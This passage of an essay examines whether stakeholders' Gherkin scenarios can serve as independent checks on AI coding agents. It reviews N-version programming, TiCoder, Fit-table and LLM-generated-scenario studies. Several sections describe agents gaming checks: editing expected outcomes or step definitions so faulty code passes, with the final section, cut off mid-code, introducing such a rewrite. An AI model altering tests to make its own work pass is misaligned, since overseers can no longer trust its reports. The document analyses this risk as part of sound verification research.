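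Algirdas Avizienis, who had helped introduce N-version programming, and three of his former students attacked the experiment in papers over the next few years. They called the programming process casual, the problem too small and the acceptance test inadequate. They argued that a more rigorous method would have removed most of the faults, and pointed to their own experiment at UCLA, in which six teams wrote a flight-control program in six languages. Of the 82 faults the teams removed before acceptance, only one pair was identical.

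In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that counting identical faults does not test independence, because two different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. The UCLA team had not published the failure rates needed for such a test. The UCLA team's 64-page specification also dictated algorithms, which left the programming teams less room to differ. A NASA-led experiment with 20 programs, in which one of the critics took part, had also rejected the hypothesis that programs fail independently.

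In 2005, Cai, Lyu and Vouk still called fault correlation a debatable topic in *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*. Lyu was one of Knight and Leveson's original critics. The critics may well have been right that better methods reduce shared failures, but the UCLA results didn't establish that versions fail independently. Knight and Leveson rejected independence only for one application, and said explicitly that this did not make N-version programming useless.

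Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). Of the 69 programs they requested, 48 passed the acceptance test. Two or more of these failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with about 115 expected by chance. Many of the faulty programs made the same geometrical mistake. To decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they calculated the circle through all three points, which is not always the smallest circle that contains them. Even so, a partly dependent check can be worth having. Majority votes among three programs failed on 131 inputs on average, compared with 387 for single programs.

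Shared failures may be most common on edge cases, where a check would be most useful. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) compared programs by twelve models on 224 problems and found that their failures coincided more strongly on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input, than on ordinary cases.

All these experiments compared programs built from a common specification. A stakeholder's scenario can draw on knowledge the agent never had, so it may share fewer errors with the agent's code, but these studies did not measure that. Even when the code and the scenario are both wrong, they may give different answers, in which case the scenario fails and somebody investigates. But when only two answers are possible, such as accepting or refusing a voucher, two wrong answers always match, so the scenario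 passes.

### The chance of catching a misreading

A small model shows how much shared error can cost. Assume that the agent has misread a request. To catch this, some scenario must exercise the disputed behaviour, which happens with probability k. The scenario's expected outcome must not repeat the misreading. Call the chance that it does repeat it c. Finally, the step definitions must test the behaviour faithfully, with probability g. The result is:

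```
chance of catching the misreading = k × (1 - c) × g
```

With k = 0.6 and g = 0.9, the chance is 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 49%, if the scenario's author rarely shares the agent's misreadings (c = 0.1). It drops to 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.9, or about 11%, if the author usually shares them (c = 0.8). These figures are illustrative, not measurements.

The product follows from the definition of conditional probability, so it does not assume that the three factors are independent. It does require each factor to be conditional on the events before it. Given a misreading, k is the chance that a scenario covers the behaviour. If one does, 1 − c is the chance that its expected outcome is free of the misreading. If both hold, g is the chance that the test is faithful.

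The value of c depends only on the rules that the agent has misread. Those are probably the confusing ones, so c could be higher than 0.05 even if the manager is mistaken about only 5% of the shop's rules. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, program 20 failed on 0.09% of all inputs but on 100% of the inputs on which program 8 failed. Its overall failure rate would make it look like an almost perfect check on program 8, but it would have missed every failure with a yes-or-no answer.

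Writing more scenarios raises k but does little to lower c if they all come from the same source. With c at 0.8 and g at 0.9, scenarios covering every disputed behaviour would still catch only 18% of misreadings. An agent that can edit the expected outcomes may raise c, and one that writes the step definitions may lower g.

The formula leaves out false alarms, in which a scenario fails although the code is right. These must be measured separately, as with the test suites that failed on both wrong code and most of the correct code. Lahiri similarly argues that a specification should accept all correct programs as well as reject wrong ones. In Sion and April's experiment, only 0.7–2.3% of the verifiers' tests wrongly rejected correct behaviour, but one bad test is enough to block a release. In the worst of four set-ups, the tests blocked 8 of 15 correct programs, even after Sion and April allowed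 for a defect in their test runner.

Suppose an agent builds 1,000 features and misreads the request for 50 of them. Scenarios with a 49% chance of catching each misreading would find about 24. If they also failed on 5% of the 950 correct features, the team would have to look into about 48 false alarms, or roughly two for every misreading caught.

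## Do stakeholders' examples catch errors that the agent's tests miss?

No controlled trial appears to have tested this directly. Such a trial would need programs that an agent had built and approved with its own tests. Stakeholders would write scenarios from what they know, without seeing the code. The agent would write the same number of extra tests as there were scenarios, so that having more checks couldn't by itself explain any advantage of the scenarios. Someone else who knew what the stakeholders needed would decide which programs were wrong, and the researchers would count how many of those each set of checks caught and how many correct programs it rejected.

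In Cuadron and Gupta's experiment, the outside verdicts that helped agents repair their work came from developers' hidden tests, so they aren't a substitute for verdicts from stakeholders' examples. Other studies cover parts of the question by testing whether people can judge examples of what a program should do and whether examples help human programmers get the requirements right.

### One example can settle an ambiguity

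Lahiri defines intent formalization as turning what a user means into something a computer can check. The form that takes the least effort is a test, which gives the right answer for one input. A contract is a rule that the output must obey for every input. Specifications complete enough for a tool to prove code correct or generate it take the most effort. A scenario is one of the low-effort forms, and Lahiri recommends using these where different models would probably write programs that behave differently.

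A request to remove duplicates from a list can be ambiguous. According to Lahiri, a typical model turns 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 into 1, 2, 3, 4, but a user who wanted every repeated number gone expects 1, 3, 4. The agent's own test will probably expect the same output as the model's code, so it will pass. The user's example fails on that code, even if the user never noticed the ambiguity.

The example's result, 1, 3, 4, is in the original order but also in ascending order, so a program that also sorts the list would pass. A second example, in which 4, 2, 1, 2 becomes 4, 1, would catch that error. Lahiri also gives a contract for this request, which says that the result must contain every number that occurs exactly once in the original list and no other numbers. The contract covers all lists, but it would accept 1, 1, 3, 4, which the first example rules out.

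### Asking the user where programs disagree

Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, describe TiCoder, a system that finds such ambiguities by comparing programs. A model writes many candidate programs for one request, along with many tests. TiCoder runs every test on every candidate and scores each test by how evenly it divides them:

```
score = smaller group / larger group
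(the groups are the candidates that pass and those that fail)
```

Suppose six of ten candidates keep one copy of each duplicate and four remove them all. A test that expects 1, 2, 3, 4 from the list above passes on six and fails on four, so it scores 4/6, or 0.67. A test that expects 1, 2, 3 to stay the same passes on all ten and scores 0. TiCoder therefore shows the user the first test, and the user says whether it is right.

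If the user answers "yes", TiCoder removes the four candidates that failed the test, and if the user answers "no", it removes the six that passed. The user can also answer "undefined" if the function isn't supposed to handle that input, in which case TiCoder removes nothing. In a second version, a user who rejects a test also supplies the right output, and TiCoder removes every candidate that produces something else. After a few questions, TiCoder gives the user the approved tests and a ranked list of the remaining programs.

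A test that splits the candidates fairly evenly can still make an unhelpful question. For one function that couldn't handle an empty list, the top-ranked test used an empty list as its input. Of 80 candidates, 8 passed, 11 failed and 61 crashed, which gave the test a score of 8/11, or 0.73. The right answer was "undefined", so the question eliminated no candidates.

Fakhoury and colleagues tried the method on 15 programmers. Most were PhD students, although Lahiri calls them professional developers. The participants judged five programs for each of three short Python problems. Four of the five were faulty programs from GPT-3.5, a much weaker model than today's, and one was correct. Participants could run the code and had 15 minutes to say which program, if any, was correct.

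Everyone used three versions of the assistant, one per problem, in varying order. One version showed all five programs immediately. Another first showed two tests and asked whether each should pass. The third showed only the inputs of those tests and asked for the outputs.

| | No questions | Pass or fail? | What is the output? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct evaluation of the code | 40% | 84% | 64% |
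| Average time | 328 seconds | 284 seconds | 254 seconds |
| Reported mental load (0–100) | 45 | 28 | 30 |

Among the accuracy results, only the rise from 40% to 84% was statistically significant, and none of the differences in time were. Mental load fell significantly with both kinds of question. Some of the gain in accuracy must come from having fewer programs to inspect, since correct answers removed one or two of the faulty ones. But going from five programs to three would raise the chance of a correct guess only from 20% to 33%, a much smaller gain.

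The third column is closer to what a scenario's author does, because the author has to supply the outcome. One problem asked for the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0. For the list 1, 2, 4, 6, the answer is 0. Everyone who saw a test expecting 0 accepted it, but half of those who had to supply the answer wrote 3. Fakhoury and colleagues point out that people might also have accepted 3 if the assistant had proposed it. In TiCoder, a wrong answer removes every correct program.

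It's hard to know whether a stakeholder would do better or worse than the participants. The shop's manager already knows the refund policy, while the participants worked from somebody else's description. But the participants could read code, and the researchers had picked tests certain to expose one or two of the faulty programs. The manager has to choose examples without that help. In terms of the earlier formula, the study gives some reason to think that people can judge an outcome correctly, but it doesn't show how often their own scenarios would reach the faulty behaviour.

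TiCoder also depends on the candidates disagreeing. If every candidate for the refund feature counted from the order date, no test would separate them on that point, and TiCoder would have no basis for asking about it. A scenario from the manager would still fail. So the study is better evidence about requests that a model interprets in several ways than about a misreading it makes every time, which matters most when an agent checks itself.

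In a larger test on 591 benchmark problems, Fakhoury and colleagues replaced the user with a reference program that always gave the right output. After five questions, the share of problems with a correct top-ranked program had risen by 16–22 percentage points for the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models and by 35–54 points for older or smaller ones. The paper's headline average is about 46 points, but its full table of results averages about 33. Real users make mistakes, so these gains are upper limits. The better models improved less, which suggests that today's models would gain less on problems this simple.

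Fakhoury and colleagues also put examples directly in the request, giving one version of GPT-4 all the tests that would later grade its code. On the easier benchmark, its first attempt was correct 81% of the time, compared with 67% without the tests, so nearly a fifth of its programs failed tests it had been given. A current agent would run the tests and try again, so it should fail them less often, but examples in a request still need to be run.

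### What examples did for human programmers

Before coding agents existed, researchers studied whether examples helped people understand requirements. Most of these experiments used Cunningham's Fit tables, which are laid out differently from Gherkin scenarios but also pair a situation with an expected result.

In *Talking Tests*, Ricca, Torchiano and colleagues (2007) gave 15 master's students six requirements for a library system containing deliberate ambiguities. Each student received three as text only and three with a Fit table added, and answered one question about each requirement. The students couldn't run the tables.

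One requirement explained how to calculate a new member's number. The software adds the day, month and year of birth, subtracts the number of letters in the name, and subtracts one more if another member already has that number. Students had to calculate the number for Tino D'amico, born on 5 April '93. The text didn't say whether to use 93 or 1993 as the year, but students with the table of examples could work it out. Six of the eight students with the table gave the right answer, 1991, and none of the seven without it did.

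The text also left open whether the apostrophe counts as a letter, but this question couldn't reveal a mistake about that. If it counts, D'amico's number is 2002 − 11 = 1991. If it doesn't, the calculation gives 2002 − 10 = 1992, but an existing member already has that number, so he gets 1991 anyway. A scenario based on him would therefore pass under both readings. The students' lecturers apparently chose this example by accident, which is easy to do.

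Across all six questions, students were right 27 times out of 45 with a table and 8 times out of 45 without one. The benefit came from four of the questions; on the other two, students were right 5 times out of 15 either way. The difference is large, but the overall statistical test probably overstates the certainty because it treated the 90 answers as independent although each student gave six.

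The experiment supports the idea that examples can supply facts that a written requirement leaves out, but it doesn't show that those facts have to be given as examples. A sentence such as "use all four digits of the year" might have worked as well. The researchers also knew where the ambiguities were because they had put them there, whereas a stakeholder usually doesn't know which part of a request an agent will misread.

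*The Use of Executable FIT Tables to support Maintenance and Evolution Tasks* (Ricca, Torchiano and colleagues, 2008) reports a follow-up that was closer to the work of a coding agent. Thirteen master's students fixed and extended two small Java programs, one for selling coffee and tea and one for recording exam results. Each student had written requests for both programs, but had Fit tables that could be run against the code for only one. The researchers graded the results with separate acceptance tests, written by someone other than the author of the tables. Programs passed about 60% of these tests when students had the tables and a little over 40% when they didn't.

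Because the graders used separate tests, the students couldn't score well just by satisfying the tables they had been given. But the students ran the tables while they worked, so the researchers measured how useful the examples were as guidance, not how many errors they would have caught in finished software. The researchers also didn't compare the tables with tests that the students had written themselves, and some of the improvement may have come from simply having tests to run.

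Later work suggests that the benefit depends on the circumstances. *Are Fit Tables Really Talking?* (Ricca, Di Penta and colleagues, 2008) reports three experiments in which tables improved correctness without significantly increasing the time taken, though the improvement varied substantially with the programmers' experience. *Guidelines on the use of Fit tables in Software Maintenance Tasks* (Ricca, Di Penta and Torchiano, 2008) draws on eight experiments, in which the benefits grew with experience and with the complexity of the requirements, and shrank when programmers worked in pairs. Pairs may have benefited less because partners already catch some of each other's misreadings, which leaves fewer for the tables to prevent.

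The benefits also shrank for web applications. *Comparing Traditional and Web specific FIT Tables* (Marchetto and Ricca, 2008), a comparison based on a questionnaire, found no significant benefit for web developers, apparently because the tables for web systems were too complex. A Gherkin scenario that lists every click on a page could have the same problem, even though the format is readable.

In an earlier experiment, reported in *Suitability of FIT User Acceptance Tests for Specifying Functional Requirements* (Melnik, Read and Maurer, 2004), student teams at two Canadian institutions had two weeks to build software that passed a set of Fit tests, which served as the specification. All the teams had the tests, as Ricca and colleagues note in *Talking Tests*. Without a comparison group, the experiment could show that programmers can work from examples, but not that they do better with them.

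Ricca's experiments also didn't involve customers, since the tables came with the course materials. Melnik, Maurer and Chiasson (2006), in *Executable Acceptance Tests for Communicating Business Requirements*, found that customers could specify requirements through acceptance tests when they worked with an IT professional, though an average customer might find the technique hard to learn. Shore, in *The Problems With Acceptance Testing*, reports from consulting that concrete examples from customers and business experts were very valuable, but that customers weren't interested in writing them in Fit. Someone else may therefore write the manager's knowledge into the scenario, and that person can misunderstand it.

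### Hand-written and generated Gherkin

A stakeholder who doesn't want to write scenarios could ask a model to draft them. Jagielski, Rojas and Abel (2025), in *Exploratory Study on Private GPTs for LLM-Driven Test Generation*, compared three ways of asking a model for tests: with a plain sentence, with Gherkin that the researchers wrote, and with Gherkin that the model wrote from a plain sentence. They ranked the hand-written Gherkin first and the generated Gherkin second. They based this ranking on a program that prints "hello world" and gave no figures for the generated version.

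For a program that prints hello world, 15% of the test files from the plain request contained a test that passed, compared with 97% for hand-written Gherkin after some repairs to missing imports. But the plain request wrongly used the word "return", although the program prints the words and returns nothing. The Gherkin version correctly mentioned standard output, which is where printed text goes, and this extra information may have mattered more than the format. On a second program, which recognises handwritten digits, the pass rates were 9% for the plain request and 7% for Gherkin.

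The generated Gherkin for the digit program also required "random string data" that nobody had requested, which shows that a draft can add a requirement as well as lose one. The study is only suggestive, because the researchers wrote the manual Gherkin themselves and measured whether the tests ran and passed, not whether they caught faulty programs.

### Which errors can a scenario catch?

Even a stakeholder who writes good scenarios will catch some kinds of error more easily than others. The examples here are invented.

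| Error | At the shop | What would catch it |
|---|---|---|
| A misread rule | The 30 days run from the order | A scenario in which the two readings give different answers |
| A missing case | An order arrives in two boxes, and the code records only one delivery date | A scenario about that case |
| Features that fail together | A customer who paid with a voucher gets the refund in cash | A scenario that uses both features |
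| A quality with no visible behaviour | The 30-day limit is written separately in five files | A review of the code |

The evidence from TiCoder and the Fit experiments best matches the case of a misread rule. The choice of example still matters a great deal. For the lamp ordered on 1 March and delivered on 10 March, the two readings disagree only about refund requests made from 1 to 9 April. If the manager picked a date at random from the 60 days after delivery, it would have a 15% chance (9/60) of falling in that period. A scenario for the last permitted day, 9 April, is certain to catch the error. Asking for an example on each side of every limit is therefore much better than asking for a typical refund.

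A missing case is hard to catch because someone has to think of it first. The agent's tests will probably leave out the second box for the same reason its code does. Somebody who packs orders at the shop may think of it immediately, because it happens every week. None of the studies above measured this advantage, because the model chose the inputs in TiCoder and the researchers chose the requirements in the Fit experiments.

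Failures that appear only when features are combined are harder to catch because there are so many combinations. A shop with 20 features has 190 pairs, and a scenario for each feature on its own may not cover any of them. A stakeholder can pick out the pairs that customers actually use, such as vouchers and refunds. Rerunning old scenarios after every change also helps catch new features that break old ones, which happened often in Cuadron and Gupta's experiment. The old scenario has to cover the behaviour that broke, but nobody has to predict which later change will break it.

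Scenarios can't catch the last kind of error, poor structure, while the software behaves correctly. If the 30-day refund limit is repeated in five files, every refund scenario can still pass. When the shop later extends the limit to 60 days, an agent may update four of the files and miss the fifth. A scenario might catch the resulting fault, but by then the poor structure has made the change harder. Hidden tests have the same limitation, so studies that grade agents only by hidden tests can't show how maintainable the code is. Scenarios can check some qualities if a stakeholder states them as behaviour, for example that the refund page must open within two seconds, but someone has to look at the code to find the five copies of the limit before they cause trouble.

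## Can stakeholders write scenarios good enough to serve as a check?

A scenario from the shop's manager could catch the refund error, but only if the manager takes part and picks a good example. Evidence from real projects isn't encouraging about whether stakeholders take part.

### Who writes scenarios today

In *On the Real World Practice of Behaviour Driven Development*, Islam (2024) studied a team at an avionics company that had adopted BDD to improve communication and manage its requirements. When Islam asked who had discussed the examples and written the scenarios, the product owner named the development team, "so not really the customers". The product owner stood in for the customer, but only clarified scenarios and gave feedback. People outside the project found the scenario files hard to follow, so the team drew them whiteboard diagrams instead. The study covered one project, in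 a company whose departments were used to working separately.

Binamungu, Embury and Konstantinou (2018), in *Maintaining Behaviour Driven Development Specifications*, surveyed 75 practitioners in 26 countries in 2017. 67% named specifications that end users can easily understand as a benefit of BDD. But some respondents described problems in written comments. One wrote that BDD "does not succeed at being legible to colleagues outside of software engineering departments". Another had used it for a couple of years and found that people who aren't involved in testing don't care about test cases, however easy they are to read. A third struggled to find time for the three amigos meeting. Only a handful of people made these comments, so they don't show how common the problems are. The 67% figure is also weak evidence, because most of the respondents who gave their job were engineers or team leads,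 who were guessing what users can understand.

*Demystifying the adoption of behavior-driven development* (Zampetti et al.) found BDD tools in about 27% of the open-source projects it sampled. Developers often changed the scenarios together with the code or after it, and most survey respondents said they write tests during or after coding. These findings suggest that many scenarios come too late to be independent, but they are weak evidence about stakeholders, since an open-source project may have no customer to ask.

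These studies show what teams do, but stakeholders may be capable of much more if asked. If they don't want to write scenarios, as Shore's customers didn't, a developer or tester could write them, as long as the stakeholder decides the expected outcome and then reads the finished scenario to make sure that outcome hasn't changed.

### What makes a scenario a good check

Practitioners have plenty of advice on writing scenarios. *Question-Based Checklist to Evaluate BDD Scenarios' Quality* draws on interviews with them and provides 12 questions for judging a scenario on eight qualities. But a well-written scenario can still pass when the code is faulty.

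To be useful as a check, a scenario should test only one rule, because the tool normally stops at the first line that fails and skips the rest. The scenario should use actual values, because "a late refund request" leaves the agent to decide what counts as late. The outcome should be something a person could observe, such as the shop accepting the refund request, because "the refund is handled properly" could mean almost anything to whoever writes the step definition.

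The scenarios also need to include refund requests that the shop refuses, because code that accepts every request will pass every scenario in which the shop accepts one.

Even all this may not be enough. Here are four scenarios for a lamp ordered on 1 March, each on the last day of the refund period or the day after:

| Delivered | Refund requested | Shop's answer | Answer if the code counts from the order | Catches the misreading? |
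|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | 31 March | Accept | Accept | No |
| 1 March | 1 April | Refuse | Refuse | No |
| 10 March | 9 April | Accept | Refuse | Yes |
| 10 March | 10 April | Refuse | Refuse | No |

The two scenarios with same-day delivery can't expose the misreading, whatever refund date they use, because the code gets the same result whether it counts from the order date or the delivery date. They look thorough because they test the limit exactly, and a manager who wanted a simple example might easily pick one like this. The fourth scenario doesn't catch the misreading either, but it would catch code that allows 31 days or has no limit.

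It therefore helps to give different values to any facts that someone could confuse. If the manager uses a different date for each event, the scenario can catch an agent that counts from the order date, even if the manager didn't foresee that error.

Writing down the rule as well as the examples makes gaps easier to see. *Three Amigos with AI* (2026), a post by the software consultancy Test Double, recommends example mapping, a meeting technique in which people write business rules on blue cards, examples on green ones and open questions on red ones. If the blue card reads "30 days from delivery" and every green card has same-day delivery, somebody may notice that no example covers later delivery. The post argues that tests usually come from one developer's reading of a plan, and that a structured conversation catches cases that a developer working alone would miss. It is based on a consultant's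 experience and offers no measurements.

### Business language or buttons and fields?

The lamp scenario uses the language of the business. A scenario can also describe what a user does on the screen, such as clicking the link "My orders", typing a date into a box, and clicking the button "Request refund". Guides to BDD generally recommend business language because it is shorter and remains valid after a redesign of the screen.

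Alshammari (2025), in *On the use of user interface specific domain Gherkin*, argues that scenarios should describe the user interface instead of using business terms, because business terms can be ambiguous while everyone can see a button. This style also requires less code. A developer must write a step definition for "the customer asks for a refund", but one standard definition for clicking a button works for every button in every project. Alshammari built a library of such steps and used it on three real systems with few additions.

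Alshammari tested scenarios written in the screen style and in business language on 94 people, half of whom had no software background. Each person saw only one style. They chose titles for five scenarios, to show that they understood them, and then chose the missing last step for five more. On average, the people without a software background got 3.46 of the five last steps right in the screen style and 2.26 in business language. This was the only statistically significant difference, and understanding was similar in both styles.

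The significant result may be due mostly to the answer choices rather than the scenario styles. The screen group chose the last step from a list of plain English sentences, but the business-language group chose from functions written in program code. People who can't program would find that harder whatever style the scenario was in. Both groups also picked from lists, so the experiment doesn't show whether participants could come up with an expected outcome themselves.

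One scenario from the experiment, about deleting a product category's picture in an online shop, shows a different problem. The business-language version has four steps and a table, and ends by checking that the category has no picture. The screen version has 17 steps and ends by checking for the message "The cover image was successfully deleted". A program that showed the message but kept the picture would pass the screen version.

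Business language also suits an independent check better because the manager can write the lamp scenario before the agent starts, when there is no screen to describe. To write a scenario about buttons, the manager would have to wait until the agent had built them or decide the design in advance. That scenario would also fail if the agent gave the button a different label, such as "Return this item". Screen steps make sense when the screen itself matters, for example if the law requires a certain button.

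Scenarios written in business language leave more to the step definitions, which the manager probably can't read. Islam's team had trouble deciding how much detail to put in a scenario, and Islam found little guidance on this. The refund scenario itself needs to include the dates and the answer so that the manager can see them.

### Letting a model write the draft

If stakeholders don't want to write scenarios, a model can draft them for a person to approve. Three recent studies asked people to rate such drafts.

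*From Law to Gherkin* (Hassani, Sabetzadeh and Amyot, 2025) had two models turn Canadian food-safety rules into Gherkin. *Behaviour Driven Development Scenario Generation with Large Language Models* (Rathnayake, Shahin and Abaei, 2026) generated scenarios from the requirements for four products of a software company. *Epic-Organized vs. Requirement-Aligned Gherkin* (Siddeeq, Abbasi and colleagues, 2026) used public requirements documents to compare scenarios generated from epics, which are groups of related requirements, with scenarios generated from a plain list.

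| | Models | Sample | Raters | Ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hassani and colleagues | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3.3 70B | 60 specifications from 30 legal provisions | 10 software students, two per specification | Mostly or fully clear: 100%; relevant: 95%; complete: 94% |
| Rathnayake and colleagues | GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Flash | 600 scenarios | 6 senior testers, two per scenario | Overall quality out of 5: Claude 4.06, GPT-4o 3.79, Gemini 3.39 |
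| Siddeeq and colleagues | GPT-4o mini | 190 scenarios from 107 requirements | 4 software researchers | Completeness out of 5: by epic 4.31, from the list 3.50 |

All six models came out between early 2024 and early 2025, so they are several generations old. Current models would probably make fewer mistakes.

The comparisons between methods are less reliable than the finding that scores were generally high. In Rathnayake and colleagues' study, a different pair of testers rated each model's scenarios, so Claude may have come first because its pair was more generous. In Siddeeq and colleagues' study, the epic version also had a much more detailed prompt and a second pass to fill gaps, so the grouping may not explain its higher scores. The four raters' agreement on individual correctness scores was no better than chance, partly because one marked much lower than the rest, but nearly all of them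 preferred the epic version.

High ratings also don't mean the scenarios would work as checks. For example, one Canadian rule requires liquid whole egg to contain at least 23.5% egg solids by weight. In Claude's draft, the Given line names liquid or frozen whole egg, the When line describes someone analysing the product, and the Then line restates the 23.5% requirement.

Hassani and colleagues present this as good practice because each scenario has a single purpose, whereas Llama's draft mixed egg solids and bacteria. It is certainly clear. But it repeats the rule without giving an example. It contains no measurement for the software to judge, and its last line describes the egg instead of the software's response. A version that could catch an error might be:

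```
Given a batch of liquid whole egg with 23.4% egg solids
When the inspector enters the laboratory result
Then the batch fails the standard for liquid whole egg
```

None of the three studies ran the scenarios against faulty and correct programs, so they didn't measure how many errors the scenarios would catch or how often the scenarios would reject good code. The raters were students, testers and researchers who judged the scenarios against a written text, and nobody asked anyone who needed the software whether a scenario expressed that need.

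The quality of a model's draft depends heavily on what the model is told. Rathnayake and colleagues gave the models only a user story, a sentence such as "As a content manager, I want to apply time-bound permissions to shared files". Average scores fell from 4.2–4.6 to 3.2–3.4.

Another model, DeepSeek-R1, gave those scores, and it doesn't seem to have been a consistent grader. GPT-4o's drafts averaged 3.55 for 200 stories in one experiment, but 4.63 for all 500 in another with the same settings. For both averages to be right, the other 300 drafts would have had to average 5.35, which is above the maximum score of 5. Still, the drop was large for all three models, and it makes sense, because a model that hasn't been given the rule that the 30 days run from delivery can only guess.

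### Approving an answer and supplying one

Suppose a model reads the shop's website and drafts this scenario for the manager to approve:

```
Given a customer ordered a lamp 35 days ago
When the customer asks for a refund
Then the shop refuses it
```

The manager knows the limit is 30 days, sees that 35 is more than 30, and approves the draft. Nothing in the draft reminds the manager that delivery matters. If someone had instead asked what happens to a lamp ordered on 1 March, delivered on 10 March and returned on 5 April, the manager would have had to work out the answer, and would probably have counted from delivery.

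A person has to use what they know to supply an outcome, but can approve a draft just by finding nothing wrong with it. People also make mistakes when they supply outcomes. In the TiCoder experiment, they did somewhat better when they judged a proposed answer than when they supplied one, though the difference was not significant. But a mistake the manager makes alone is less likely to match the agent's. If the manager approves a model's mistake and the agent has read the same website, the scenario and the code will probably share that mistake.

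As a compromise, the model could draft the situation and the action and leave the outcome blank for the manager to fill in. This would save most of the writing and let the manager make the decision. But the model could still leave out the delivery date, so the manager would also need to be able to add facts.

Omissions are harder to notice than errors because the reader has nothing to look at. Hassani and colleagues consider omissions the most serious risk in their drafts, since software that ignores a rule missing from the scenarios will still pass. They expect reviewers to spot invented content more easily.

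One example concerns food made abroad. If the label names the Canadian company the food was made for, the words "Imported by" or "Imported for" must come before the name, in English and French, unless the label shows where the food came from. The model's draft required the company's name and address but left out those words, so a label without them would have passed.

Both raters saw that something was wrong with that draft, which they could compare with the legal text. A quarter of the study's ratings (30 of 120) reported at least a minor omission, which the headline figure of 94% "mostly or fully complete" doesn't show. There was no answer key, so nobody knows how many omissions both raters missed. The shop's manager would have a harder task, because there is no full written policy to compare with the draft.

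Results from Siddeeq and colleagues give some reason to doubt that people can judge completeness by reading. For one document, about a password manager, the epic version had 37 scenarios and the other had 24. A program that compared the meaning of the texts matched 84% of the requirements to a scenario in the epic version and 91% in the other. Yet raters gave the epic version 4.25 for completeness and the other 3.50. They may have taken the extra scenarios as a sign that less was missing. But this is only one document and the program is a rough measure, so the raters may have been right. A better test would remove scenarios from a complete set and count how often reviewers notice, but none of the three studies did this.

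### Drafts as reminders

A draft can also remind people of cases they would have forgotten. Rathnayake and colleagues imagine a tester, Sarah, who asks a model for scenarios about file permissions that expire. The output brings up time zones and what happens when someone moves a file to a folder with different permissions, both of which Sarah might have missed.

This is plausible, and it may be the best reason to use drafts. A model that suggested "the order arrives in two parcels" would help the shop even if its proposed answer were wrong, because the manager would then have to decide on the right one. But Sarah's story is only an illustration. In the experiments, the prompts called for one scenario about the most important "happy path", where everything goes well, so the models had no chance to suggest forgotten cases.

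In the prompt for the epic version, Siddeeq and colleagues asked for at least one failure or unusual case in each feature. On average, only 67% of the features had one, compared with 81% in the version without that request. They counted cases by searching for words such as "fail" and "invalid", so they might have missed a scenario in which the shop "refuses" a refund. Even so, a team can't assume that a draft covers refusals just because they asked for them in the prompt.

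The order of work could matter. If the manager writes a few examples before seeing any draft, those examples come from the manager's own knowledge. The model can then suggest missing situations, preferably as questions. Rathnayake and colleagues warn that drafts could replace valuable conversations with stakeholders.

### Scenarios that reject good work

A scenario can also be so strict that correct software fails it. Another Canadian rule requires inspectors to determine the quantity of a packaged liquid as if it were at 20 °C. The model's draft required the software to show a warning and refuse to record any measurement taken at another temperature. That draft would reject a correct program that measured a drink at 8 °C and calculated its volume at 20 °C. Both raters objected to the invented warning, and one pointed out that calculating the volume was more practical.

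People write overly strict tests too, as some of the developers' hidden tests in Cuadron and Gupta's benchmark appeared to be. The shop's manager could make the same mistake by requiring the exact message "Your refund has been accepted" when any clear message would do.

An overstrict scenario may do more damage with an agent than with a human developer. A developer who thinks a scenario is wrong can ask about it, but an agent told to make every scenario pass may change correct code to fit the wrong one, and nothing will then look wrong. The draft import-label scenario was both too strict and too lenient. It required the company's name on labels, although this provision only says what must come before the name if it appears, and it would have accepted labels without the required words.

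When a scenario fails, someone who understands the requirement should confirm that the scenario is right before anyone changes the code. There will be fewer disputes over whether the scenario or the code is wrong if scenarios leave out details the stakeholder doesn't care about. For example, the step "the shop accepts the refund" allows any wording and screen design.

### The cost of upkeep

Scenarios also become wrong when the business changes. If the shop extends its limit to 60 days, the scenario in which it refuses a refund on 10 April will reject correct code until someone updates it. The scenarios closest to a limit are the best at catching errors, but they are the first to go out of date when it moves.

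The more scenarios repeat a rule, the more scenarios need updating when it changes. In the survey by Binamungu and colleagues, 61% of respondents said that duplication can make specifications difficult to extend and change, and 43% said it can make them hard to understand. Some teams effectively could no longer change parts of their system because finding and editing the related examples was too difficult. The product owner in Islam's study felt they had to understand much of the system to avoid writing a scenario that somebody else had already written.

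These complaints predate coding agents, which can find and edit 50 scenarios in minutes. That removes much of the labour that led Shore to give up on automated customer tests. But if the agent changes the expected outcomes as well as the code, the scenarios stop being an independent check. When the refund limit changes, the agent could instead list every scenario that mentions it, and the manager could decide the new expected outcomes. That might take a few minutes for four scenarios, but a manager given 200 would probably approve them all without reading them.

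## Who connects the scenario to the code, and can that link be trusted?

The manager's scenario checks nothing until someone writes its step definitions, and that is often the job of the agent whose work the scenario should check. The *Agent Guidelines* of pytest-gremlins, a Python testing project, have a single "Dev Agent" write the step definitions and then the code that makes them pass. *Testers Driving the Development*, by farhan5248, describes a process in which a tester supplies the test cases while Claude writes the main code and updates the test code that connects to it. A developer used to put the cases in order and supervise, but no longer takes part.

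### From a sentence to a result

According to its documentation, Cucumber takes each line of a scenario and looks for a step definition whose pattern matches the text after the keyword. It then passes the values in that text, such as the lamp's two dates, to the definition's function in order.

The function in the lamp's Given step has parameters named `ordered` and `delivered`, but Cucumber assigns the dates by position and ignores the names. A programmer who listed the parameters in reverse order would swap the dates and get no warning.

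The function saves the new order on `this`, an object that a scenario's steps share, so that the When step can use it. Course notes from MSOE, an engineering university in Milwaukee, point out that Cucumber essentially ignores the keywords Given, When and Then. The notes add that a scenario could consist entirely of Then lines, so starting a line with "Then" doesn't make its code check anything.

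A step fails only if its function raises an error, as `assert.equal` does when two values differ. According to Cucumber's reference, the function's return value has no effect, even if it is "false". A step is undefined if no definition matches it and ambiguous if several do. After a failed or undefined step, Cucumber skips the rest of the scenario. A pass therefore means that every step had a matching function and no function raised an error.

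### One wrong word

Suppose the agent's refund code still counts from the order date, so that the lamp scenario fails with sound step definitions. The agent can now change the refund code or the step definition. If it works from its own reading of the policy, it may treat the step as the faulty part and write this:

```
Given("a lamp ordered on {date} and delivered on {date}",
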